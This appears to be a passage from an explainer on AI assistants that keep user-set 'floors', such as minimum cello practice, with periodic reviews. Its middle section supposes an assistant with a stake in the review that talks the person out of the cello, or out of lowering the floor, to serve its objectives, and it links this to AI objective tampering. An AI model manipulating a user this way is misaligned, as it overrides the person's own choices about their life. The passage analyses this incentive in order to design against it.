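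If the person can change the floor instantly, they might lower it after one bad rehearsal and regret it a month later. A waiting period before irreversible actions, such as selling the instrument, would guard against this while still letting the person skip practice the same evening. Floors could also expire after a year unless the person renews them, with a reminder first, so that forgotten floors don't persist. During the same review, the person can add components, such as climbing, which now needs protection too.

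It also helps if floors are easy to change. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies its floors while the model writes an answer, by adjusting the probability of each next piece of text, so a new floor doesn't require retraining. The researchers chose this approach partly because acceptable levels vary between users and situations.

The assistant should have no stake in the outcome of the review. In the example with 20 hours, lowering the floor from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the total from 0.50 to 0.86. An AI that counts this as an improvement has a reason to talk the person out of the cello, perhaps by pointing out every wrong note. Smith and colleagues describe a remedy for a related problem, in which an AI tampers with its own objectives. The AI evaluates each action by its current objectives, so it gains nothing by changing them. With a floor, however, this remedy creates the opposite incentive.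 If the assistant judges next year by today's floor, it has a reason to talk a person who wants to lower the floor into continuing the cello.

The simplest precaution is to keep the review out of the assistant's planning. The person could receive the questions on a fixed date and in fixed wording, with a record of how much they have played and what they have given up in other components to meet the floor. The person then sets the new floor, and the assistant plans the next year around it.
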